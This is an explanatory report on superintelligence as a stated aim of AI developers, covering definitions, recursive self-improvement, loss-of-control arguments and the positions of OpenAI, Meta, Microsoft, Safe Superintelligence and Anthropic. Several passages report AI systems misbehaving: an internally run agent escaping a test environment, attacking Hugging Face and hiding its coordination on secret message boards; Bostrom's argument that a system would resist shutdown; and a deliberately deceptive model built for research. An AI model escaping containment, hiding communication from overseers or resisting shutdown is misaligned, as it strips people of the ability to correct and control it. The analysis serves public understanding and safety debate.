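# Superintelligence as the stated goal of AI developers, and what it means for planning and policy

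## What superintelligence means and how it became a company goal

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the most capable people at most or all kinds of intellectual work. None of the leading AI companies claims to have built it, but several say they are trying to. Governments have to decide whether to prepare for it, slow it down, forbid it or wait. The idea is older than these companies. A statistician and a philosopher introduced most of the terms used to discuss it between 1965 and 2014, when AI systems could do little of what they do now.

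### Good's machine and Bostrom's book

The British statistician I. J. Good was the first to set out the idea carefully. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

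Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's AI models. He also thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and much of the later argument is about that condition.

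The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which defined it as a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but does nothing else falls far short of this definition because it lacks the required breadth. In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence alongside book learning.

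Bostrom's book also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which Grace (2014) summarised in *Superintelligence 5* for an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The three are not fully interchangeable. Grace pointed out that someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one.

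Bostrom's reasons for thinking machines could become superintelligent are mostly about hardware and copying. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and a computer can be much larger than a brain. Engineers can also edit and duplicate software, so once one copy has learned a skill, every later copy can start with it, whereas each human expert takes decades to train.

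### AGI, superintelligence and where the line falls

Most people in the field treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a stage before superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive or economically valuable work. It could do a competent professional's job, whereas a superintelligence would do it better than the best professional alive.

Published definitions of AGI and superintelligence overlap. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kolt defines superintelligence as AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, so one system could easily satisfy both definitions.

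People who agree that superintelligence lies beyond AGI still disagree widely about how capable a system must be to qualify. For example, they could disagree about a system that far outperforms the best individual specialist at every kind of desk work, from tax law to planning a chemical synthesis. A chemist with a good AI assistant would still do slightly better than this system, and a drug company with five thousand staff would still develop better drugs.

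This system is superintelligent by Good's definition because it far surpasses any one person. It does not meet the definition in OpenAI's policy proposals, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which define superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. It also falls far short of the description in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), which is AI potentially wiser than all of humanity combined.

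OpenAI's clause about AI help is easy to omit. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, left it out when reporting the company's proposals, describing superintelligence simply as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. The clause changes the test considerably because the human competitor improves whenever AI assistants improve. If the assistant is the system being tested, passing means that the human partner adds nothing. A company could truthfully announce superintelligence in Good's sense well before it had achieved it in OpenAI's sense, and a law against building superintelligence would begin to apply at a different point under each definition.

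Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has added to the confusion by using "Super Intelligence" as its name for all artificial intelligence, including systems that are clearly not superintelligent.

### Recursive self-improvement

Good's explosion now usually goes by the name of recursive self-improvement. It is a loop:

1. An AI model does AI research: it proposes ideas, writes the code, runs experiments and reads the results.
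2. That research yields a better model.
3. The better model does more research, and does it faster or better than the first one did.
4. That yields a better model still, and the cycle repeats.

People expect the loop to shorten the gap between AGI and superintelligence because an AGI, by definition, can do the work of a human AI researcher. Progress until then depends on a few thousand specialists, but a company with AGI could run as many researchers as its computers allow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) adds that if computing power then becomes the limit, AI may ease that too by helping to design and produce faster chips. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that reaching human-level AI might take decades or centuries, but that the step from there to superintelligence was likely to be much quicker, taking weeks or hours in one scenario.

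The 2014 book puts this as an equation, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, sets out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as they can hire and spend. Once the system does most of the research itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, effort grows with the system's ability, and the pace of improvement depends on how recalcitrance, the bottom of the fraction, changes. Suppose effort is proportional to ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the growth in effort, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to ability,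 each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is an intelligence explosion in the full sense.

Bostrom classified possible transitions to superintelligence by how long they would take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

Grace did not dispute the logic of this argument but doubted that the effect would be large. Many tools help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its engineers spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. For this feedback to matter, a project has to supply most of its own useful inputs, which means rivalling what the whole outside world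 contributes. Grace found no argument in the chapter that an AI project would quickly grow that large. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point. The writer Kevin Kelly had a different worry, that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. In AI research, the obvious slow process is running experiments. However quickly researchers think, they still have to wait two months for a two-month training run.

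These objections date from a time when no AI system could do AI research. They are still a guide to what we should measure, which is how much of the work AI does and how much that speeds up the whole process.

The companies in a position to run this loop are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A company that falls behind is no longer a frontier developer. The term also appears in California law, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

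### Alignment and the loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system on a very large amount of data, reward the outputs they want, and then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Alignment is the work of making the system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because good behaviour in testing is only indirect evidence of what the system will do elsewhere.

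When developers notice that an ordinary AI system is misaligned, they can switch it off and retrain it. The fear is that a superintelligent system could foresee this and prevent it. Bostrom gives two reasons in his book for taking this fear seriously. First, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have decent aims. Second, some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal. For example, a system can't finish its task if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off whatever the task is.

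The computer scientist Yann LeCun has objected that machines would have no built-in drive for self-preservation. He may well be right, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on such a drive. It applies to any system that persistently pursues a goal and can work out what would get in the way. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers will build such systems and whether they can train them to accept correction anyway.

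Amadori and colleagues survey the ways experts have proposed that humans could lose control of AI. At one end, a single system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. At the other, humans lose control without a revolt, handing over one economic and political function after another because machines do each of them better, until no human can take any of them back. The survey also covers two rival outlooks. In one, the operators keep control and the first to build superintelligence dominates everyone else. In the other, AI replaces a great deal of human labour without overturning the existing order. Andrea Miotti, one of the four authors, heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

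Loss of control is the central fear because it could be permanent and because it threatens whoever builds the system along with everyone else. Frontier developers share this fear. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question". By November 2026 the company had gone further, holding that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The chief executive's reason was that people may be unable to control AI that is far beyond their understanding.

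### From philosophy to company strategy

In 2009 Bostrom wrote that even human-level AI did not seem imminent. Fourteen years later OpenAI thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The word moved into company strategy over roughly the same period:

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London to build general AI.
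- **July 2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **December 2015:** OpenAI starts as a nonprofit, also to build general AI.
- **22 May 2023:** OpenAI publishes its post on governing superintelligence.
- **2024:** Ilya Sutskever, until then a leading scientist at OpenAI, co-founds Safe Superintelligence.
- **June 2025:** Meta reorganises its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- **6 November 2025:** Microsoft announces its MAI Superintelligence Team, under Suleyman.

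At first, and for more than a decade, the goal was general AI, and "superintelligence" was a word for what might come afterwards. Since 2024, companies and departments have used the word in their names. When Microsoft formed its superintelligence team, Goldman and Kahn wrote that the label was better marketing than science for the time being, and noted that scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce superintelligence.

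Those two doubts are separate, and they lead to a third question. The first is whether developers mean what they say or use the word to attract investors and staff. The second is whether they can build superintelligence, whatever they intend. The third is what governments should do before anyone knows. Answering one question does not settle the others. A sincere company can fail, and a company that chose the word for its advertising value could still build superintelligence by making each model more capable than the last. Governments have the least room to wait, since a short gap between AGI and superintelligence would leave them little time to act once it was clear whether developers could build it.

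## Developers that name superintelligence as their goal

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence have all said in published documents that they intend to build superintelligence. They mean different things by the term. Microsoft's version is narrow enough that Bostrom might not have called it superintelligence, and Safe Superintelligence does not define the term on its website. The companies also disagree about who should control superintelligence. Meta wants to give everyone a superintelligence of their own, while OpenAI wants society to decide how far any superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

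### OpenAI

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote the company's May 2023 post on governance, which defined superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and gave two reasons for building it. They expected it to make the world much better, through economic growth and help with problems that people struggle to solve alone. They also thought that stopping it would be riskier and harder than it looks. Because superintelligence costs less to build every year and more groups are joining in, they thought preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

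The second reason doesn't establish that OpenAI should build superintelligence. If nobody can stop superintelligence, somebody will probably build it, but the argument also needs the unstated premise that the world is safer with OpenAI among the builders.

They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to cap how much AI capability grows each year. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically what AI systems may do, but admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this.

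In 2015 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to *Superintelligence is a dragon* in the technology newsletter Platformer. By September 2024 he thought it might be only a few thousand days away, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032, both within the ten years that OpenAI had thought conceivable in 2023. In December 2024, according to TIME, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and matter much less, with "a long continuation" between it and superintelligence.

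In January 2025, OpenAI changed its stated goal from AGI to superintelligence. In an essay called "Reflections", Altman (2025) wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was now aiming beyond it, for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He did not explain what he meant by that phrase. He said the purpose was to speed up science and so make the world richer.

A month later, in "Three Observations", Altman explained why he expected progress to continue. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore multiplies the cost by the same amount, so if one step costs ten times as much, two steps cost a hundred times as much. Altman thought this was worth paying because, in his view, the economic value of each step grows even faster than the cost. He could point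 to years of measurements for the logarithmic rule, but he gave no data for the claim about economic value, which his argument mostly depends on.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, and that AI's help with AI research was already a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He proposed to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Society would set broad bounds, and users would have a lot of freedom within them.

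OpenAI was more guarded that November. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and says research might show that the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028. The 2026 forecast was too cautious, because by August of that year, as Platformer noted, Anthropic was reporting that an unreleased model had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis.

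The November 2025 post also states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". But a developer can train a system and run it internally for months without deploying it to the public. In 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about public deployment would not have prevented this.

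OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper said the transition to superintelligence was "already underway", as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reported. The paper's evidence was that frontier systems had gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and would soon reach projects that take months. This is good evidence of rapid progress, but it does not measure whether a system can outperform people who have AI to help them, which the paper's definition of superintelligence requires. A system could finish a month-long project alone and still do it worse than an expert using the same system.

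Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's latest position on 30 November 2026. They wrote that OpenAI would not build superintelligence at all if doing so "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. They also proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI would measure that gap partly by perplexity, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

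The biggest change here is that OpenAI no longer thinks solving alignment is enough. In June 2025 Altman planned to solve alignment and then spread the technology, but OpenAI now doubts whether people could control even a perfectly aligned system. The limits it wants can rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

OpenAI's position on whether to stop has changed less. In 2023 it argued that stopping superintelligence was close to impossible, and in 2026 it pledged to stop under one condition. A company can hold both views, but the 2023 argument is a reason against keeping the pledge, because a less careful developer may go ahead if OpenAI holds back. Altman and Brockman propose shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They complained that when OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, it didn't know whether its rivals worked to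 comparable standards.

The statement also does not define what would count as surrendering control, or name anyone outside OpenAI who would decide that it was about to happen. A company that believes its safeguards are adequate can keep the pledge and still build superintelligence. If people lose control gradually, there may be no single decision to which the pledge applies.

As in 2023, OpenAI intends to build superintelligence, wants limits that also bind its competitors, and thinks the public should settle the largest questions. The November statement calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI's plan for who would enforce the limits has become vaguer. In 2023 it proposed an international inspectorate, whereas it now proposes that developers agree on common standards and that "society" decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

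### Meta

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's aim of giving everyone a superintelligence that knows them well and helps with their own goals. He wrote that he had seen "glimpses" of Meta's AI systems improving themselves, slowly, and concluded that superintelligence was in sight. The letter does not define superintelligence and is mostly about what it should be used for. Zuckerberg contrasted his aim with that of unnamed others who wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He thought the rest of the decade would determine which approach prevailed, and added that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly.

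His essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, develops this preference into a theory of safety. He expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years", and rejects what he takes to be the usual plan, perfecting one benevolent system before releasing it. He argues that people want incompatible things, so any single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'. In a democracy, people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check. Superintelligent agents could do the same if each one served a different person or business and no agent or owner dominated the rest. He concludes that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone.

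His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, people would first use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

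This is a persuasive argument against monopoly. A government or company with the only superintelligence would be very hard to resist, and its good intentions at the start would be a poor guarantee of how it would act later. Zuckerberg is also right that developers who keep their strongest models to themselves make this danger worse. In the interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise.

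But Meta's pricing plan weakens the lawyer example, because Meta will offer free versions and auction additional computing power. When a large landlord and a tenant go to court, both will have a superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord's might work on the case for a month and the tenant's for a minute. If Altman's logarithmic rule is right, each extra dollar gets the landlord less, so the contest may still be fairer than it is now, though it would not be equal.

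In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg about open models but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems of Meta's design. If a billion people rent their agents from one company, that company still has control despite the wide access. Releasing the models openly helps spread control, and Meta has resumed doing so for some of them. Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check that each release meets them.

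### If one system escapes everyone's control

The lawyer example depends on both lawyers obeying their clients and everyone accepting the judge's ruling. If one lawyer obeys nobody and has worked out how to avoid the court, giving the other side a lawyer too no longer makes the outcome fair.

Distributing AI systems widely might still help contain one that escaped human control. If people controlled millions of systems about as capable as the escaped one, the defenders would have far more computing power and could probably contain it. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its systems after a security incident. But this defence works only if the other systems reliably follow their operators' instructions and the escaped one is not too much more capable than they are.

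Loyalty is doubtful because copies of a model share its faults. A billion agents running the same model are closer to one check than to a billion, since whatever makes one disobey may affect them all. Zuckerberg wants several developers whose models have different values, which would reduce this problem. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how it could arise. According to Platformer, the agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their way out of the test environment, and rebuilt them after OpenAI found and deleted the first ones. Checks and balances depend on agents competing, but these agents cooperated. They all belonged to one company, so the incident is weak evidence about how agents from rival developers would behave.

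On loyalty, Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it acts against them, so developers will have had to solve alignment by the time billions of people use these agents. This does not follow, because people often adopt things that serve them badly. Altman's example of misaligned AI in *The Gentle Singularity* was the social media feed, which learns what keeps people scrolling and overrides what they would prefer in the long run. Billions of people use such feeds, including Meta's. An agent's popularity is also no evidence of how it will act in situations its users have never put it in.

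The essay itself contains the best argument that one system could get too far ahead. Zuckerberg imagines a self-improving system that finds a way to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. Such a system, he concedes, could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. It is easy to work out how small a fraction. If the system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs the rest when

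*s* × *k* > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

With *k* at 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%.

Zuckerberg proposes that developers and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. By his own figures, this may not be enough. If developers devoted 98% of the world's computing to people and 2% to a self-improving system, the 2% would do about twice as much effective work as the 98%. The proposal works only if everyone else quickly gets the same efficiency gains. He also notes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months. That would restore the balance if the system's lead grew slowly and its discoveries leaked, but a system trying to escape control would have good reason to keep them secret.

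He also hopes that several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems check one another, but admits that people may have no way to expect benevolence from systems they don't direct. If a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, he wants developers to "coordinate and adjust". His board's new powers would not help much then, because they cover the release of models, and a self-improving system could become dangerous before anyone released it.

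So the distribution argument fails if one system escapes, unless that system is at most slightly ahead of loyal rivals. The argument addresses which people should control superintelligence and assumes that some people will. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes a similar objection and adds that Zuckerberg has no plan for an irreversible disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg mainly proposes to address biological risk by controlling physical materials, developing cures faster and adjusting if harmful examples begin to appear.

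AI models, including one of Meta's, had already hacked other companies at least three times by the time the essay appeared. Models that get loose today are still weak enough for people to stop. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, asked why Meta thought that it or anyone could control something far smarter and faster.

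### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that Microsoft wants to build "humanist superintelligence". He starts from the usual idea of superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance, but describes Microsoft's goal as a set of systems that address particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He explicitly rejects an "unbounded and unlimited entity".

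Suleyman's reason is that nobody knows how to control unbounded superintelligence. Every laboratory and government that had a system that keeps improving itself would have to keep containing and aligning it indefinitely. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to this problem. He expects narrower systems to be easier to control, and wants Microsoft to put avoiding harm ahead of accelerating. He also concedes that less safe designs might develop faster, and that overcoming this advantage will require companies and governments to coordinate.

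Medicine is his main example, and he expects medical superintelligence within a few years of November 2025. Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system on puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which readers diagnose a patient from the symptoms. The system solved 85% of them, while doctors solved about 20% and ordered more expensive tests. The doctors in that study worked without colleagues, reference books or AI tools, so the gap in a real hospital would be smaller.

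Microsoft's stated goal differs from OpenAI's under Bostrom's definition, because a system that outperforms every doctor but can't draft a contract is too narrow to be a superintelligence, as a chess program is. If Microsoft kept to this description, it could fully achieve its goal without building what OpenAI and Meta say they are building. Many of the worst fears about loss of control would not apply to its system.

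The boundary may not hold. "Tend towards" is a loose phrase, and one of Suleyman's three examples is a very general product, an AI companion that helps anyone learn, act and be productive. The medical system isn't narrow either. MAI-DxO directs other models through the steps of a diagnosis, and it scored highest when directing o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. If the best specialised systems are general models with specialised instructions, a company pursuing medical superintelligence has to build or buy something close to the general kind. A company with superintelligent systems for medicine, energy, law and software would also have most of the breadth that Suleyman wanted to avoid. It would be fairest to call humanist superintelligence a different goal that may well require the same research.

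### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". Because it has no other products to sell, it expects to avoid the short-term commercial pressures that other developers face.

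Two years later, the company still described its goal in the same words in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (Safe Superintelligence and NVIDIA, 2026). The press release describes an investment by the chipmaker NVIDIA that will multiply Safe Superintelligence's computing power about tenfold. Neither the press release nor the company's website gives a date for reaching superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, was 5 to 20 years away.

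This plan is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. In "Reflections", Altman argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, so that developers learn from what goes wrong and society has time to adapt. A company that releases nothing until it has a safe superintelligence doesn't get those lessons, but it also has no weaker products that people could misuse and no quarterly sales to protect.

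The "safety ahead" condition is hard for outsiders to check because doing so requires measures of both safety and capability, and the company has published neither on its website. NVIDIA invested after getting what the press release calls "rare access" to closely guarded research. Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious ones remain. The company also doesn't explain who would control a safe superintelligence, which would matter a great deal if it were the first to build one.

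### xAI and Alibaba

When Elon Musk's company xAI launched in July 2023, it said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk predicted then that superintelligence was five or six years away. He thought the safest kind would be "maximally curious", because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This approach relies on the hope that the system will have that motive, and gives people no way to correct the system if it doesn't.

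Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. He described a progression in which AI first learns from humans, then acts to assist them, and finally learns directly from the physical world.

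The four companies with the fullest statements compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Microsoft | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Outperforms the smartest people even when AI assists them | "Beyond human capacity", as a personal agent | Far beyond human performance, in chosen domains | None on its website |
| **Purpose** | Faster science and wider prosperity | Helping individuals pursue their own goals | Solving particular problems, such as diagnosis | A safe superintelligence is itself the goal |
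| **Expected date** | Possibly by the early 2030s | "In the next few years" | Within a few years for medicine | 5 to 20 years from 2025, in Sutskever's estimate |
| **Who controls it** | People, within limits that developers and society set | Each user, with Meta's board approving release criteria | Humanity, with AI kept subordinate | Not stated |
| **Conditions** | Alignment and control before deployment; never build it if that surrenders human control | Most computing power stays on people's goals | Limited autonomy; avoiding harm comes before speed | Safety stays ahead of capability |

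## Developers that describe a similar goal in other words

Anthropic and Google DeepMind train some of the most capable AI models in the world, but neither company calls its goal superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes about "powerful AI", which, as he describes it, would count as superintelligence under most definitions. Google DeepMind says it is working towards AGI, which is nominally a lower goal, but its own scale for measuring AGI has superintelligence at the top.

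### Powerful AI

Amodei defined powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about how AI could improve the world. He dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype and science fiction. His definition has six parts:

1. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
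2. It can do whatever a person can do when working remotely, such as using the internet, ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It does all of this better than the most capable humans.
3. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
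5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of geniuses matters at least as much as their intelligence, though it gets less attention. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years' worth of human work every year.

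In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI is likely to arrive if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". These laws describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power. The essay dates from June 2026, so he meant roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. In January he had written only that powerful AI could be that close.

### Whether powerful AI is superintelligence

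Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Amodei's powerful AI, his "country of geniuses", would easily outdo any one person, and differs from Good's machine only in covering "most relevant fields" rather than all of them. It also fits two of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, since it is very fast and runs as many copies. It need not be the third kind, which has thoughts no human could have. A system only slightly smarter than the best scientists would qualify as superintelligence if it had enough copies.

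It is less clear whether powerful AI meets OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform the smartest people even when they have help from AI. Amodei compares powerful AI only with people working without it. If a good biologist using the system could still catch some of its mistakes, it would not meet OpenAI's definition.

The most demanding numerical definition comes from Google DeepMind researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish at least ten times sooner. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't build a superintelligence to do the work. The 2010 limit also gives the test a fixed standard, which OpenAI's definition lacks.

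Powerful AI would have more than enough labour to meet the DeepMind researchers' standard. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years do 500,000 years of work, and a million copies running at ten times human speed would do 20 times as much in a single year. But Amodei points out that many experiments can't be hurried, because cells and animals grow at a fixed speed. He still thinks that enough talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. If he is right, powerful AI would roughly meet the standard even in a field where slow experiments are a serious obstacle.

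Commentators disagree on what to call Amodei's "powerful AI". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* notes that others might call it AGI or even superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" is a good substitute for "AGI", but he equates it with superintelligence when he criticises Anthropic for racing to build it. He also complains that Amodei writes as if progress mostly stops once AI reaches the level of the geniuses. Amodei does expect AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions will increasingly limit what the extra intelligence achieves.

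Anthropic's staff use the word "superintelligence" more freely than Amodei does. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic had said was happening faster than it expected.

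### Why Anthropic builds what it calls dangerous

Anthropic justifies developing powerful AI by arguing that somebody will build it anyway. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI seems inevitable because market forces drive it, but that people can do a lot to change the risks. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

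One reason to be at the frontier is that some safety research needs advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes how, in 2023, Hubinger's team was working on a version of Anthropic's model, Claude, with an open goal of answering questions helpfully and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, would remove the deception. This experiment requires a model capable of deceiving people.

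The other reason is influence over rivals, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He says its good practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match them. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

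Anthropic recently promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. Mowshowitz calls both commitments excellent but adds that neither company has given evaluators everything that level of access implies.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic tries to draw rivals towards better safety practices while also competing with them to build superintelligence, which makes them go faster. This might be a good trade if the best practices were good enough to keep superintelligence under control, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the competition would only bring superintelligence sooner, with nobody knowing how to control it.

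On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a more public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates in economics and physics.

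The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that Anthropic has pushed recursive self-improvement harder than any other company by concentrating on AI that writes code. It gives no figures for the other companies, so the comparison is hard to check. There is better evidence that Anthropic treats self-improvement as a selling point. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for its share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. By September, Claude was reportedly writing more than 90% of the code for Anthropic's own software. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the petitioners, contrasted the company's public warnings with its pitch to investors.

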